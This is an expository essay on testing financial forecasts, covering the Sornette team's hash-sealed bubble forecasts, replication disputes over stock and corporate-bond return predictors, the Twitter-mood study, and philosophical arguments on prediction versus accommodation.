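Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, hypothesized that researchers can diagnose a bubble before it ends, and that they can forecast a range of dates for its end "with a reliability better than chance (which remains to be quantified)". The team distrusted backtests because researchers keep adjusting their methods to past events. It cited liability, ethics and speculation as reasons for keeping its forecasts secret at first, and thought readers would learn more about its methods from a full set of forecasts opened together than from one released every month or so.

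The forecasts came from fitting this formula to past prices:

$$\ln P=A+B\,|t-t_c|^{\alpha}+C\,|t-t_c|^{\alpha}\cos\left(\omega\ln|t-t_c|+\phi\right).$$

Here $P$ is the price, $t$ is the date and $t_c$ is the date on which the bubble ends. The other six letters are numbers that the computer adjusts to fit the data. In a bubble, $B$ is negative and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so the price rises more and more steeply as $t_c$ approaches. In his talk, Sornette described an investment that returns 5% in its first year, then 10%, 20% and 40%. He attributes this pattern to investors imitating one another, so that each rise encourages a bigger one until the growth becomes unsustainable.

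The cosine term adds waves, each shorter than the one before by a factor of $e^{2\pi/\omega}$. With $\omega=10$, a typical value in the team's studies, each wave is a little over half as long as the previous one. If prices follow this pattern, the shrinking gaps between past waves show when the bubble will end. But a formula with seven adjustable numbers can also fit many price histories that contain no such pattern.

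Each week the team fitted the formula to thousands of price series, using many start and end dates for each. It chose the assets that matched best and fitted the formula again to artificial versions of their prices, made by rearranging the errors of the first fit. The middle 90% of the many resulting estimates of $t_c$ formed one forecast window, and the middle 60% formed a narrower one. These percentages describe the spread of the estimates, and only a track record can show whether 90% of bubbles end inside the 90% windows.

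The team sealed its forecasts by posting the hashes on arXiv, a public archive of research papers that dates every version of a document and keeps the old ones. Each new version repeated the earlier hashes, so the document served as a public list of them. The team promised to open the files about every six months and to reveal all forecasts, "be they successful or not."

It also stated that it was not running a similar experiment elsewhere, and pointed out that the archive was visible. A visible archive does not rule out a hidden one, but the researchers had put their names and their university's to the statement.

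The first seals were weak because they used only MD5. The team published these hashes for three files on 2 November 2009, two years after the PlayStation demonstration. Four days later, in response to concerns about MD5, it added stronger SHA-2 hashes, so the secure timestamp for those forecasts is 6 November. The delay hardly matters for forecast windows that lasted weeks or months, and the team is unlikely to have prepared a set of files with matching hashes.

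### The four forecasts of 2009

The team sealed a fourth forecast on 23 December and opened all four files on 3 May 2010.

| Asset | 60% window | 90% window | What happened by late April 2010 | The team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian stock index | 27 October – 29 November 2009 | 19 October – 17 December 2009 | Growth stopped, and the index later fell 11% in 30 days | Success |
| Merrill Lynch index of euro-area company bonds | 27 October 2009 – 16 January 2010 | 11 October 2009 – 9 February 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9% a year, starting before the forecast | Bubble had already ended |
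| Gold | 5 November 2009 – 25 February 2010 | 13 October 2009 – 7 September 2010 | Fell 13% in 68 days, then levelled off | Success |
| Cotton futures | 31 December 2009 – 16 March 2010 | 5 December 2009 – 9 April 2010 | Fell 12% in 32 days, then rebounded | Partial success or failure |

The 11% fall in Brazil came roughly two weeks after the wider window had closed. The team still counted the forecast as a success because two other measures had turned inside the window. The share of the previous 90 days on which the index rose had peaked at 65% and then dropped to about 50%. A smoothed estimate of the growth rate had fallen to nearly zero.

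The bond forecast had the weakest support from the start. Only 11 of the 619 date ranges the team tried for it matched the formula, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil and 118 of 417 for gold. After the forecast, the bond index never fell by more than 0.7%. By May the team had developed a "bubble index", which it said would have led it to reject this asset. That is a good reason to use the bubble index in later rounds, but the forecast was still wrong about when the bubble would end.

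Gold fell soon after the forecast, and the fall began inside the narrower window. The wider window was generous, running until September 2010, four months after the team announced the result and more than ten months after the last price it had used. The team's written method kept only estimates within six months of that price. The hash proves that nobody changed the file later, but not that the team followed its own method when writing it.

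Cotton also fell inside its window, but the team reported that similar falls had occurred in the previous year. The price then recovered, and the team concluded that it had found a "baby" bubble that was still growing.

Readers counted these results differently. The university's press release, also called *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), reported that all four assets had shown a clear regime shift, but the team's paper found no clear change in cotton. In *Econophysicists Develop and Test "Bubble Index"*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, the user eldavojohn counted two successes out of four. The hashes could not settle the disagreement because everyone already had access to the same unaltered files.

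### Success without a definition

The team had acknowledged this problem in its first protocol, where it wrote that readers would have liked a precise definition of success and left this for future work. Its main goal for the time being was to timestamp the forecasts while it looked for good ways to judge them.

The sealed forecast specified a range of dates, but not what had to happen on them for it to count as correct. The end of a bubble could be a crash or a levelling-off, and the team also counted the bonds' change from fast to slower growth as a change of regime. MIT Technology Review (2009) had already noted after the Shanghai forecast that a bubble can end without a crash.

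Sornette, Woodard and two colleagues later defended this feature of the model in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (2011), writing that the model is "for bubbles, not for crashes" and does not specify what happens after $t_c$. This position is theoretically consistent, but it makes the forecasts very hard to prove wrong. A price cannot accelerate forever, so a forecast that the acceleration will end within a few months has a good chance of coming true for any fast-rising asset.

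The falls in the table are also less remarkable than they look. If a price follows a random walk with no trend and an annual volatility of 20%, its largest drop from a peak to a later low over six months will average about 15%. Brazil, gold and cotton fell by 11%, 13% and 12%. A rising trend would make this average somewhat smaller, and higher volatility would make it larger.

The first hypothesis, that the team can diagnose a bubble in progress, was even harder to test. The researchers complained that economists have no agreed definition of a bubble. In later rounds, they judged their diagnoses partly by the bubble index, which measures how well their formula fits the price. Using it to confirm a bubble that the same formula had identified is partly circular.

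The first round of the experiment tested the researchers' judgement as well as their model. According to the press release, they had so far written an individual expert report for each asset and hoped to make the selection fully automatic.

### The second round

In May 2010 the team chose seven assets and sealed them in a single file. The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) gave forecast windows for only four of them.

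| Asset | 60% window in 2010 | 90% window in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium futures | 5 June – 5 July | 16 May – 22 July |
| Platinum futures | 2 June – 4 August | 23 May – 16 September |
| NASDAQ stock index | 5 July – 12 August | 28 May – 19 August |
| FTSE EPRA US property index | 18 May – 16 July | 13 May – 22 August |

For cotton, gold and oil, the team predicted only that a bubble existed. It priced all three in Swiss francs, as it did palladium and platinum. Gold returned to the list within days of the report that its earlier bubble had ended, which suggests that the bubble had only paused. Cotton's return was consistent with the team's view that its bubble was still growing.

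The analysis was dated 12 May, but the archive received the hash on 31 May. By then, all four of the wider windows and one of the narrower ones had opened, so the independent timestamp can't show that the team made its forecasts before any fall in those first weeks. The team could easily have avoided this by uploading the hash on the day it finished the analysis.

The team opened the file on 1 November 2010, as promised. The archived document lists the assets and windows but no scores. The team posted its analysis of the results on the observatory's website.

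### The third round

Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, sealed a file listing 27 assets, 25 of them with forecast windows. The assets included the FTSE 100, the Hang Seng index, Starbucks, sugar and the Australian dollar. They opened the file on 2 May 2011 and scored each forecast 1 (best), 0 or −1 (worst), calling these scores "somewhat subjective".

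For the first hypothesis, that a bubble existed, 24 of the 27 assets scored 1 and the other three scored 0. For the second, about when the bubble would end, 15 of the 25 forecasts scored 1, five scored 0, three scored −1, and the cells for copper and sugar are blank. The 15 include the Major Market Index, an index of large US companies; its entry is unclear but probably means 1.

Excluding the blanks, the success rate is 15 of 23, or 65%. But many of these assets fell at the same time. The published table has an asterisk beside each asset that had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data used in the forecasts. The following tally groups the timing scores by whether the asset has an asterisk.

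| | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major correction within three days | 13 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| No such correction | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear (Major Market Index) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 18 scored assets that were part of the correction, 13 were successes. Only one of the four assets outside it was a success, the technology company F5 Networks. Jakarta's stock index scored 0, and Starbucks and the equipment-hire company United Rentals each scored −1. Four assets are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the high overall score clearly depended on a single event.

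The 13 successes were therefore nowhere near 13 independent tests. Some of the indexes even contained many of the same companies or commodities, such as the NASDAQ-100 and the NASDAQ Computer index. If the results of $n$ forecasts have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, their success rate is only as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasts. For 25 forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, this is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.2, it is only about four.

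A further difficulty is that some of the corrections may have started before the archive dated the hash. The team used prices up to Wednesday 10 November, wrote its document on Thursday and uploaded the hash on Friday. If the three days were calendar days counted forward from Wednesday, the corrections began on Thursday or Friday.

An immediate fall also counted in the team's favour, because 23 of the 25 wider windows had already opened by 10 November. The two windows that lay wholly after the upload were for Taiwan's stock index, which scored −1, and F5 Networks, which scored 1.

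None of this suggests that the team waited for prices to fall and then wrote the forecasts. Its windows depended on fits to earlier data, and a group trying to cheat would presumably have given itself fewer failures. For cotton, the 60% window was just 12–13 November, and the price corrected within days. That is impressive for a single forecast, but it would be much stronger evidence if the team had sealed the forecast a week earlier.

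### The missing chance rate

The second hypothesis required reliability better than chance. In the first protocol, the team acknowledged that it had yet to quantify this. It dropped those words in the second and third rounds but still left the statistical tests for later.

The assessment of the third round depends heavily on the missing number, the share of comparable assets that would have scored 1. If that share were half and the 23 scored forecasts were independent, the chance of at least 15 successes would be about one in ten. If the share were 40%, the chance would be about one in 80. But the assets are correlated, which makes that many successes much less surprising than either figure implies.

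A fair test could, for example, have defined success as a fall of at least 10% from a peak inside the 90% window. For each sealed asset, the team could have chosen several others that had risen as much over the previous year but did not fit the formula. Applying the same window and rule to these assets would have given the success rate expected by chance for that particular week. If 70% of the comparison assets had also fallen in November 2010, a 65% success rate for the forecasts would show no skill.

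The team was well placed to do this because it already scanned thousands of price series every week. It could also have sealed the comparison assets in the same file and had them all scored by someone who did not know which assets were which. Blind scoring would have addressed the subjectivity that the researchers acknowledged.

The protocol mentioned the error diagram as another suitable method. It plots the share of events that a forecaster misses against the share of time covered by warnings. Random warnings covering 40% of the time will catch about 40% of the events, so a useful method has to catch more than that. To draw the diagram, the forecaster must first define an event and then count the crashes that came without a warning. The experiment reported only the assets on its list, so its scores don't account for the bubbles that the team missed.

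### The authors' defence and later tests

Sornette's main defence of the experiment was that publishing everything in an international archive protected the team from accusations that it was "just releasing the successes". The archived documents support this claim. The team opened the files for all three rounds on or close to the promised dates, and the files included failures.

Critics had good reason to ask for such a record. The 1990s paper *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* disclosed that an analysis of the same kind of accelerating waves had predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds for the end of May 1995. One of the paper's authors spent $1 million of a fund's money on options that would pay off if bond prices fell. The crash did not happen, and the fund narrowly avoided a loss. The paper expressed less concern about the failed prediction than about a later publication that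 reported a success for the method without mentioning the failure.

In June 2010, Falkenblog's *Dishonest Forecasters* (2010) made a similar complaint about Sornette, saying that his 2002 forecast of a US stock market crash in 2003–2004 had been badly wrong and did not appear on his website. A reader replied that Sornette was honest because he used hashes and had openly admitted his wrong forecasts. Both may have been right, since the promise to open every file covered only forecasts sealed from November 2009 onward.

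Sornette said that if his team proved its case, "the textbooks will have to be rewritten". The economist Silvio Borner of Basel University told Swissinfo, in *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles*, that this claim was daring and immodest, although he agreed that standard theories had failed in the financial crisis. He added that timing is crucial because an investor who bets against a bubble too early can lose everything.

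The 2011 reply to critics offered a more technical defence. The researchers generated 200 artificial price series from their formula, added a large amount of random noise, and fitted the formula to the first 240 days of each. The bubble ended on day 300, and their estimates of that date averaged day 296, with a standard deviation of about 20 days. This shows that the fitting method can find the right date when prices follow the formula, but not that real prices follow it.

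Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, examined how often the pattern appears in data that should not contain it. Many researchers fit the formula to prices and then test whether the errors keep returning to zero, which they treat as evidence of a bubble. Grobys randomly resampled S&P 500 returns, which destroys any pattern over time, and applied the same procedure. At its strictest usual setting, the test should have detected the pattern in 1% of these series, but it did so in 85% of the monthly series and 83% of the daily ones.

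Grobys then set new thresholds that kept false alarms at the intended rate, and the real S&P 500 data no longer showed a significant pattern. The daily data ran from 1980 to 1986, ending shortly before the crash of October 1987, one of the formula's best-known examples. An earlier study by other researchers had reported a false-alarm rate of only 0.2%, but it used a modified model and artificial prices that Grobys considers unrealistic.

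These results show why a good fit is no substitute for counting successes and comparing the count with a known chance rate. They do not give the false-alarm rate of the Financial Bubble Experiment, which selected its assets by fitting many date ranges and applying its own filters. The observatory continued to issue forecasts, and *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble* (Sornette, Demos and colleagues) reviewed predictions from an automated version of the observatory's analysis. Automation removes some of the judgement from choosing the assets, but the forecasters were again assessing their own forecasts.

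## Independent replication of published predictors

Finance researchers use the word "replication" for several exercises, which can find different errors.

| What the replicators do | Errors they can find | What they will usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code on the authors' data | Published numbers that the code does not produce, and mistakes visible in the code | Faults in the data file, and overfitting |
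| Rebuild the result from the published description and raw data | Coding mistakes, misdated data and steps that the paper left out | Overfitting |
| Test the claim on a new period or market | Overfitting, and patterns that have since faded | The reason for a failure |

Anyone who built Harvey's ticker-letter portfolio from the same data would get the same t-statistic of 3.23, so only new data would show that the result was due to chance.

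Replicators can also keep the original period but change the method, for example by giving tiny companies less weight. If the result then disappears, it depended on the original method, but the authors may have made no mistake. Much of the dispute over stock-return predictors arises because people call all these exercises "replication".

### Why estimates of the replication rate range from 35% to 98%

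The predictors in dispute are company characteristics, such as the past year's return or the ratio of book value to share price. Researchers rank stocks by one of these characteristics, buy those at one end of the ranking and bet against those at the other. They call the profit an anomaly if standard theories of risk cannot explain it.

In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) tested 452 published predictors of stock returns, known as anomalies. They weighted stocks by company size and set the cutoffs between groups using only New York Stock Exchange companies. This limited the influence of microcaps, the smallest listed companies, which make up about 60% of US firms but only 3% of the market's value. Under these rules, 65% of the anomalies had a t-statistic below 1.96, and 82% fell short of 2.78, a threshold that allows for multiple testing.

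Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote their own code from the descriptions in the original papers and tested each predictor on its original period. Of 161 predictors that had clearly been significant in those papers, 158 had a t-statistic above 1.96 in their tests.

Chen and Zimmermann argue that many of the failed replications in the other study were of results nobody had claimed. The 452 anomalies came from 240 characteristics, and the rest were the same strategies rebalanced at different intervals. Only 118 of the 240 characteristics had shown clear evidence of a profit in the original papers. Chen and Zimmermann reproduced 117 of those, and the remaining one had a t-statistic of 1.93. One of the characteristics without clear original evidence was research spending relative to sales, which had "little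 if any relation" with returns according to the paper that introduced it.

The 98% success rate may be slightly too high, because replicators look harder for mistakes when their result disagrees with the original. In an earlier version of their work, Chen and Zimmermann failed to reproduce one predictor until they found an error in their own code. They were right to fix it, but an error that moved a result closer to the published one would be harder to notice.

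Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, show how the rate changes with each choice.

| Choice, added to those above it | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Use a longer sample, 15 more factors and different portfolio rules | 55.6% |
| Drop factors that the original studies had not found significant | 61.3% |
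| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Adjust for multiple testing by a conventional method | 75.6% |
| Adjust with a model that estimates all the factors together | 82.4% |

The new portfolio rules included sorting stocks into thirds instead of tenths and capping the weight of the largest companies. The other large step was the move to alpha, the part of a strategy's return that its exposure to the market does not explain. If $R_t$ is the strategy's return in month $t$ and $M_t$ is the market's return above the risk-free rate, alpha is the constant in

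$$R_t=\alpha+\beta M_t+e_t.$$

Suppose a strategy buys steady stocks and bets against volatile ones, so it tends to lose when the market rises and has a $\beta$ of −0.5. If the market earns 0.6% a month and the strategy earns nothing, its alpha is 0.3% a month. Hou and colleagues would count this as a failure, and Jensen and colleagues would count it as a success. An investor who held only this strategy would have made no money, but an investor who already owned the market could have used it to reduce risk without lowering returns. The choice between average return and alpha therefore depends on what the original paper claimed.

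The model in the last row starts by assuming that every alpha is probably close to zero, which lowers the estimates. It also uses the performance of similar factors, which makes them more precise. In this sample the two effects cancelled out. The rate was again 82.4% when Jensen and colleagues applied the model to data from 93 countries, which is better evidence against overfitting than any test on the original US data. Two of the three authors work for AQR, an investment company that may use similar methods.

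### Returns after the sample ends and after publication

McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies until 2013. For each one they bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They then estimated

$$R_{it}=a_i+b_1S_{it}+b_2P_{it}+e_{it},$$

where $R_{it}$ is the return on predictor $i$ in month $t$. $S$ is 1 between the end of the original sample and publication, and $P$ is 1 after publication. Because each predictor has its own constant $a_i$, the regression compares its later returns with its own earlier ones.

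The predictors' average return in the original samples was 0.58% a month. It was 26% lower (0.15 percentage points) after the samples ended and 58% lower (0.34 points) after publication.

Overfitting and informed trading can both cause a predictor's returns to fall. An overfitted predictor should weaken as soon as the original sample ends, whereas trading weakens a real one only once investors know about it. To separate the two causes, McLean and Pontiff used the interval between the end of a sample and publication, which averaged 56 months.

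They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, because some investors would have read early drafts and begun trading on them. That makes the remaining 32 points a lower limit on the effect of publication. Both limits are imprecise. The fall in returns behind the 26% figure has a standard error of 0.077 percentage points, so the true fall could be anywhere from about zero to half of the original return.

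Other evidence suggests that investors responded to publication. Trading volume in the affected stocks rose, and short sellers increased their bets against the stocks that the predictors ranked lowest. Returns held up better where trading was expensive or risky. Published predictors also began to rise and fall together and stopped moving with unpublished ones, as they would if the same funds were trading them. The fall in returns after publication was still 53% when McLean and Pontiff removed changes that affected all predictors in the same month, such as cheaper trading.

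A later comparison makes it harder to attribute so much of the decline to publication. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory. They matched each published predictor with ratios that had a t-statistic above 2 in the same original sample. After those samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their return and the matched ratios kept 51%.

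If unpublished, data-mined ratios fade just as much as published predictors, publishing a predictor may not be what makes it fade. The comparison is imperfect, though, because many of the mined ratios resembled published predictors. Funds that trade on a published measure of company investment will also erode the profit from a similar unpublished one.

The timing of the decline is evidence against overfitting as its main cause. Chen and colleagues selected the 20 groups of ratios that had performed best between 1963 and 1980. On average, their returns did not fall from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they were 40% of the original level. If noise in the early sample had produced the returns, they would have disappeared in 1981. Cheaper electronic trading and wider knowledge of the patterns fit the later date much better, although nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

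Jensen and colleagues cite work by Jacobs and Müller, who found that predictors' returns declined reliably after publication only in the United States. This is further evidence that the original researchers did not merely fit noise in US prices, since such predictors should not have worked abroad.

### Published predictors since 2005

A predictor can be real and still be useless to a fund today. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) measures the returns of about 200 published anomalies before and after the end of 2005, with and without the smallest companies. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs.

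| | All stocks | Roughly the 3,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Most of the original papers correspond to the top left cell, and most large investors to the bottom right. In the bottom right cell, the median annual Sharpe ratio was 0.11, and a third of the anomalies lost money even before costs.

Chen and Welch then asked whether the best survivors were anything more than lucky. If every anomaly were worthless, the t-statistics would still vary because of sampling noise, with a variance of about 1. Only variance above that indicates real differences, so they estimate the share of each return that is not luck as

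$$1-\frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(t)}.$$

The variance was 1.09, which gives a share of about 8%. This adjustment cut the best anomaly's return from 0.66% a month to 0.06%.

Chen and Welch conclude that the anomalies were genuine but that investors have since traded them away. The figures from after 2005 show only how small the remaining returns are, so this conclusion depends on the earlier studies of why returns fell. Those studies are not fully independent of this one, because Andrew Chen co-wrote three of the papers discussed here, and all three use the data set he built with Zimmermann. Chen and Welch tested the anomalies one at a time, in their standard form, and did not examine strategies that combine them using machine learning.

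### One data set and 164 answers

Two competent teams can disagree without either making a mistake. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 research teams the same 17 years of trading data on Europe's most actively traded stock-index future. Each team tested the same six hypotheses and wrote a short paper. One hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed over time, which the teams tested by estimating its average change per year. Each team had to choose how to measure efficiency, how often to sample prices and which extreme values to remove.

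The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points and the middle 80% spanned 27.3. Menkveld and colleagues call this kind of spread a nonstandard error, because it comes from the lack of a standard method. The teams' own standard errors, which measure only sampling error, implied a spread of 3.4 points for the middle half, so a reader who relied on one team's standard error would have missed the larger source of uncertainty.

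If the estimates had followed a normal distribution with the same interquartile range, the estimates of two randomly chosen teams would have differed by more than 4.7 points half the time. A single replication that differs from the original by that much is therefore weak evidence of an error in either. Agreement is also weaker support than it seems, since a third team might have chosen a different method from both. A pre-analysis plan would not solve this, because each team could commit in advance to a different method.

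The spread was smaller for questions that left teams fewer choices, such as the trend in a market share. It was also smaller among papers whose results were easier to reproduce or that reviewers rated more highly, and it narrowed as teams revised their work after feedback. Someone rebuilding a stock predictor from a detailed description has fewer choices to make than these teams did, so the disagreement should usually be smaller. Replicators who depart from the description can address this by reporting results for a range of reasonable choices.

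### The corporate-bond factors

Some disagreements come from mistakes. *Common risk factors in the cross-section of corporate bond returns* (Bai, Bali and Wen, 2019) proposed that three factors besides the overall bond market explain why some company bonds earn more than others: the risk of large losses, the risk of default and the difficulty of selling a bond. Other researchers adopted the model as a standard benchmark.

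In 2021 Alexander Dickerson, a doctoral student at Warwick Business School, tried to rebuild the factors and got different results. He assumed the mistake was his own until he found a student at McGill University who had run into similar trouble, according to Financial Advisor's *A Grad School Number Cruncher Shakes Up the World of Bond Quants*. His supervisors encouraged him to try other bond databases. Cesare Robotti, a later co-author, recalled in an article for Warwick Business School that those databases matched Dickerson's results and not the published ones.

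Dickerson, Mueller and Robotti (2023), in *Priced risk in corporate bonds*, traced the difference to errors in the dates. From August 2004 to December 2014, the published figures for the loss and default factors were a month early, so February's return appeared as January's. The liquidity factor was a month late in 2015 and 2016. The published loss factor had a correlation of 0.26 with the rebuilt one, but shifting the dates raised the correlation to over 0.9.

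The misdating helps explain why the factors had looked valuable. The rebuilt loss factor had a correlation of 0.79 with the bond market, so most of its return was a reward for holding bonds. The misdated series had a correlation of 0.28. If a factor seems to move independently of the market, its $\beta$ is low and nearly all of its average return counts as alpha.

The published factors also showed much milder losses than the rebuilt ones. The default factor's worst month was −8.8% in the original and −21.9% when rebuilt. Bai and colleagues had limited extreme returns after the fact, which an investor holding the bonds could not have done. With correct dates and without those limits, the four-factor model had no better Sharpe ratio than the bond market alone.

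Rerunning the original tests on the published factor file would have reproduced the published results, including the errors. A test on later years might have shown that the model performed poorly, but not why. Dickerson found the cause by rebuilding the factors from individual bond trades and comparing them month by month with the originals. The comparison was possible because Bali had posted the original factors online. They disappeared from the authors' websites soon after the critique became public, but Dickerson and colleagues had kept a copy and republished it.

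The *Journal of Financial Economics* retracted the 2019 paper in 2023, at its authors' request. It was the journal's first retraction, and by then hundreds of papers had cited the work. The notice acknowledged a "temporal misalignment". Bai told Bloomberg News that the authors had asked Georgetown University to determine whether the errors were "unintentional mistakes or misconduct". In *Corrigendum—The Macroeconomic Uncertainty Premium in the Corporate Bond Market*, Bali, Subrahmanyam and Wen replaced the four-factor model they had used in a 2021 paper.

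Similar problems were common in bond research. Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti (2026), in *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis*, rebuilt 108 bond signals and identified another source of false profits. Suppose two bonds are each worth $100, but month-end trades record one at $99.50 and the other at $100.50. A strategy that favours cheap bonds will buy the first and bet against the second. If both trade at $100 a month later, the strategy appears to have made about 1%, although neither bond's value has changed. Using prices from different days for the ranking and the return removes this effect. When this was done for a strategy that bets last month's price moves will reverse, the monthly return fell from 0.99% to 0.09%.

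They tested each signal in four versions, and only 26 of the 432 versions had an alpha that survived an adjustment for multiple testing. They also repeated the analysis with 648 different rules for cleaning the data. For a typical signal, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.35 percentage points a month, slightly more than the average return of 0.33%. In this market, publishing the exact cleaning rules therefore matters about as much as publishing the signal's formula.

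### Twitter mood and a scoring tool nobody else had

Dickerson could rebuild the bond factors because Bai and colleagues had described how to construct them from trading data that other researchers could obtain. In *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2011) scored nearly ten million tweets from 2008 on six moods, using their own tool, which other researchers could not obtain. They reported that the level of calm helped predict changes in the Dow Jones index a few days later. A neural network given past values of the index and the calm scores correctly predicted the Dow's direction on 13 of 15 trading days in December 2008.

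Readers can check much of this without the tool. The same network, given only past values of the index, was right on 11 of the 15 days. Adding calm raised that to 13. A model whose true accuracy was 11 in 15 would get at least 13 right about 19% of the time. The network with calm was also the best of several versions with different mood inputs, which makes its score even less surprising. The earlier evidence that calm led the Dow came from testing seven mood measures at seven time lags. If none of the measures had any predictive value, two or three of those 49 tests would still be expected to pass at the 5% level.

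Replicators can also build a substitute for an undisclosed part of a method. Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, made their own mood scores by counting words and using standard text-analysis programs. They could not reproduce the published pattern of significant results. They found a significant effect of mood in the original months, but it disappeared when they extended the sample back into 2007.

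A failure with substitute scores is ambiguous, because the original tool may have measured calm better. The result for the longer sample is more informative, because the substitutes showed an effect in 2008 but not once the earlier data were included. Poor measurement is a less convincing explanation for that later failure. A coincidence during the financial crisis would explain both findings.

Even without releasing the tool, Bollen and colleagues could have reduced the doubt by publishing its daily scores. Others could then have rerun the tests, tried different periods and looked for misdated entries like those in the bond factors. They could not have told from the scores alone whether the tool had used information from later days. To rule that out, its owners would have to publish each new score before the market opened.

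## What advance forecasts show about a model nobody can inspect

Such advance scores would have let outsiders test the Twitter mood tool without seeing it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about whether success on new data (prediction) should count for more than an equally good fit to data the model's builder already had (accommodation).

### Hitchcock and Sober's argument

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) argues that prediction matters when it provides information about overfitting that we cannot get directly.

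1. All data contain noise, so a model that matches past data too closely has fitted some of the noise, and its forecasts will suffer.
2. Someone who can see the model and the data can assess this directly. It then makes no difference whether the model or the data came first.
3. Someone who cannot see the model does not know whether its builder guarded against overfitting.
4. An overfitted model fits past data at least as well as a sound one, so a good fit does not help to tell them apart.
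5. An overfitted model is less likely than a sound one to forecast new data accurately.
6. Accurate forecasts of new data are therefore evidence that a hidden model is not overfitted.

Suppose one hidden model in ten has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the rest are worthless, and all of them have excellent backtests. A given model then has a 10% chance of being good, and its backtest doesn't change that. Over five years of new data, 59% of the good models but only 2.3% of the worthless ones would reach a t-statistic of 2. A model that reaches 2 therefore has a 74% chance of being good.

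For the direct assessment in step 2, Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike information criterion. It estimates how well a model will predict new data by

$$\ln P(\text{data}\mid\text{best-fitting version of the model})-k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable settings. If a model with two settings has a log-probability of −1,000, its score is −1,002. Ten more settings might raise the log-probability to −994, but the score would fall to −1,006, so the simpler model would probably forecast better.

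They apply this to two imaginary scientists. Penny builds a model on the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it.

| What an outsider knows | Whose model to prefer |
|---|---|
| The two models are identical | Neither |
| Both models and their scores | The one with the higher score |
| Both scientists used the criterion to choose a model | Annie's, because she used more data |
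| Both matched the data they had exactly | Penny's, because she could not overfit data she had not seen |
| Neither the models nor how the scientists chose them | Penny's |

Prediction is therefore not always better. To test her model, Penny had to build it on less data, and she would have gained nothing from doing so if both scientists had guarded against overfitting.

Step 2 is the hardest to apply to trading rules. Douglas and Magnus point out in *State of the field* that someone can reduce a formula with many adjustable numbers to one with a single setting by fixing the others as constants, and that there is no formal rule for when this is legitimate. The winner among Bailey and colleagues' 8,800 rules, "buy on the eleventh business day and hold for four days", has no adjustable settings once its numbers are fixed, so an inspector who saw only that line would think it a very simple model.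 Advance forecasts are therefore useful even for a rule that anyone can read, if nobody recorded the search that produced it.

### Two identical models

Many philosophers have denied that it matters whether a hypothesis is proposed before or after the data are seen. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) begins with William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, supports the hypothesis.

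A 1988 thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes the opposite view attractive. One person watches 99 coin flips, writes down the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 prove correct. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip. Maher argues that this person probably has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is one in $2^{99}$.

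Shorter records are much less persuasive. If one forecaster in 1,000 has a perfect method and the others guess, there is only a 51% chance that a forecaster who makes ten correct calls in a row has the method, compared with 99.9% after twenty.

Marc Lange changed the coin-flip example so that the flips alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched them is then about as credible as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Advance forecasts add the most credibility when the data look random and outsiders cannot see what connects them, as is usually the case with market returns and a hidden model.

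A harder case arises when two firms have the same model. Suppose one firm fixed a trading rule in 2016 and forecast the next ten years well. In 2026 a second firm fits a rule to those ten years and arrives at the same one. An investor who knows only how each firm built its rule should prefer the first firm's. Once the investor learns that the rules are identical, this preference makes no sense, because the first firm's ten years of forecasts are a fair test of both rules and the two firms will make the same forecasts from then on.

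The firms themselves still differ. Only the first has shown that it can build a rule that works on new data, which matters if both must replace the rule next year. This supports what philosophers call weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction matters as a sign of something else, such as a sound model or a reliable builder. Keynes could accept most of this, but outsiders cannot follow his advice to judge the builder's reasons directly, because they cannot see them.

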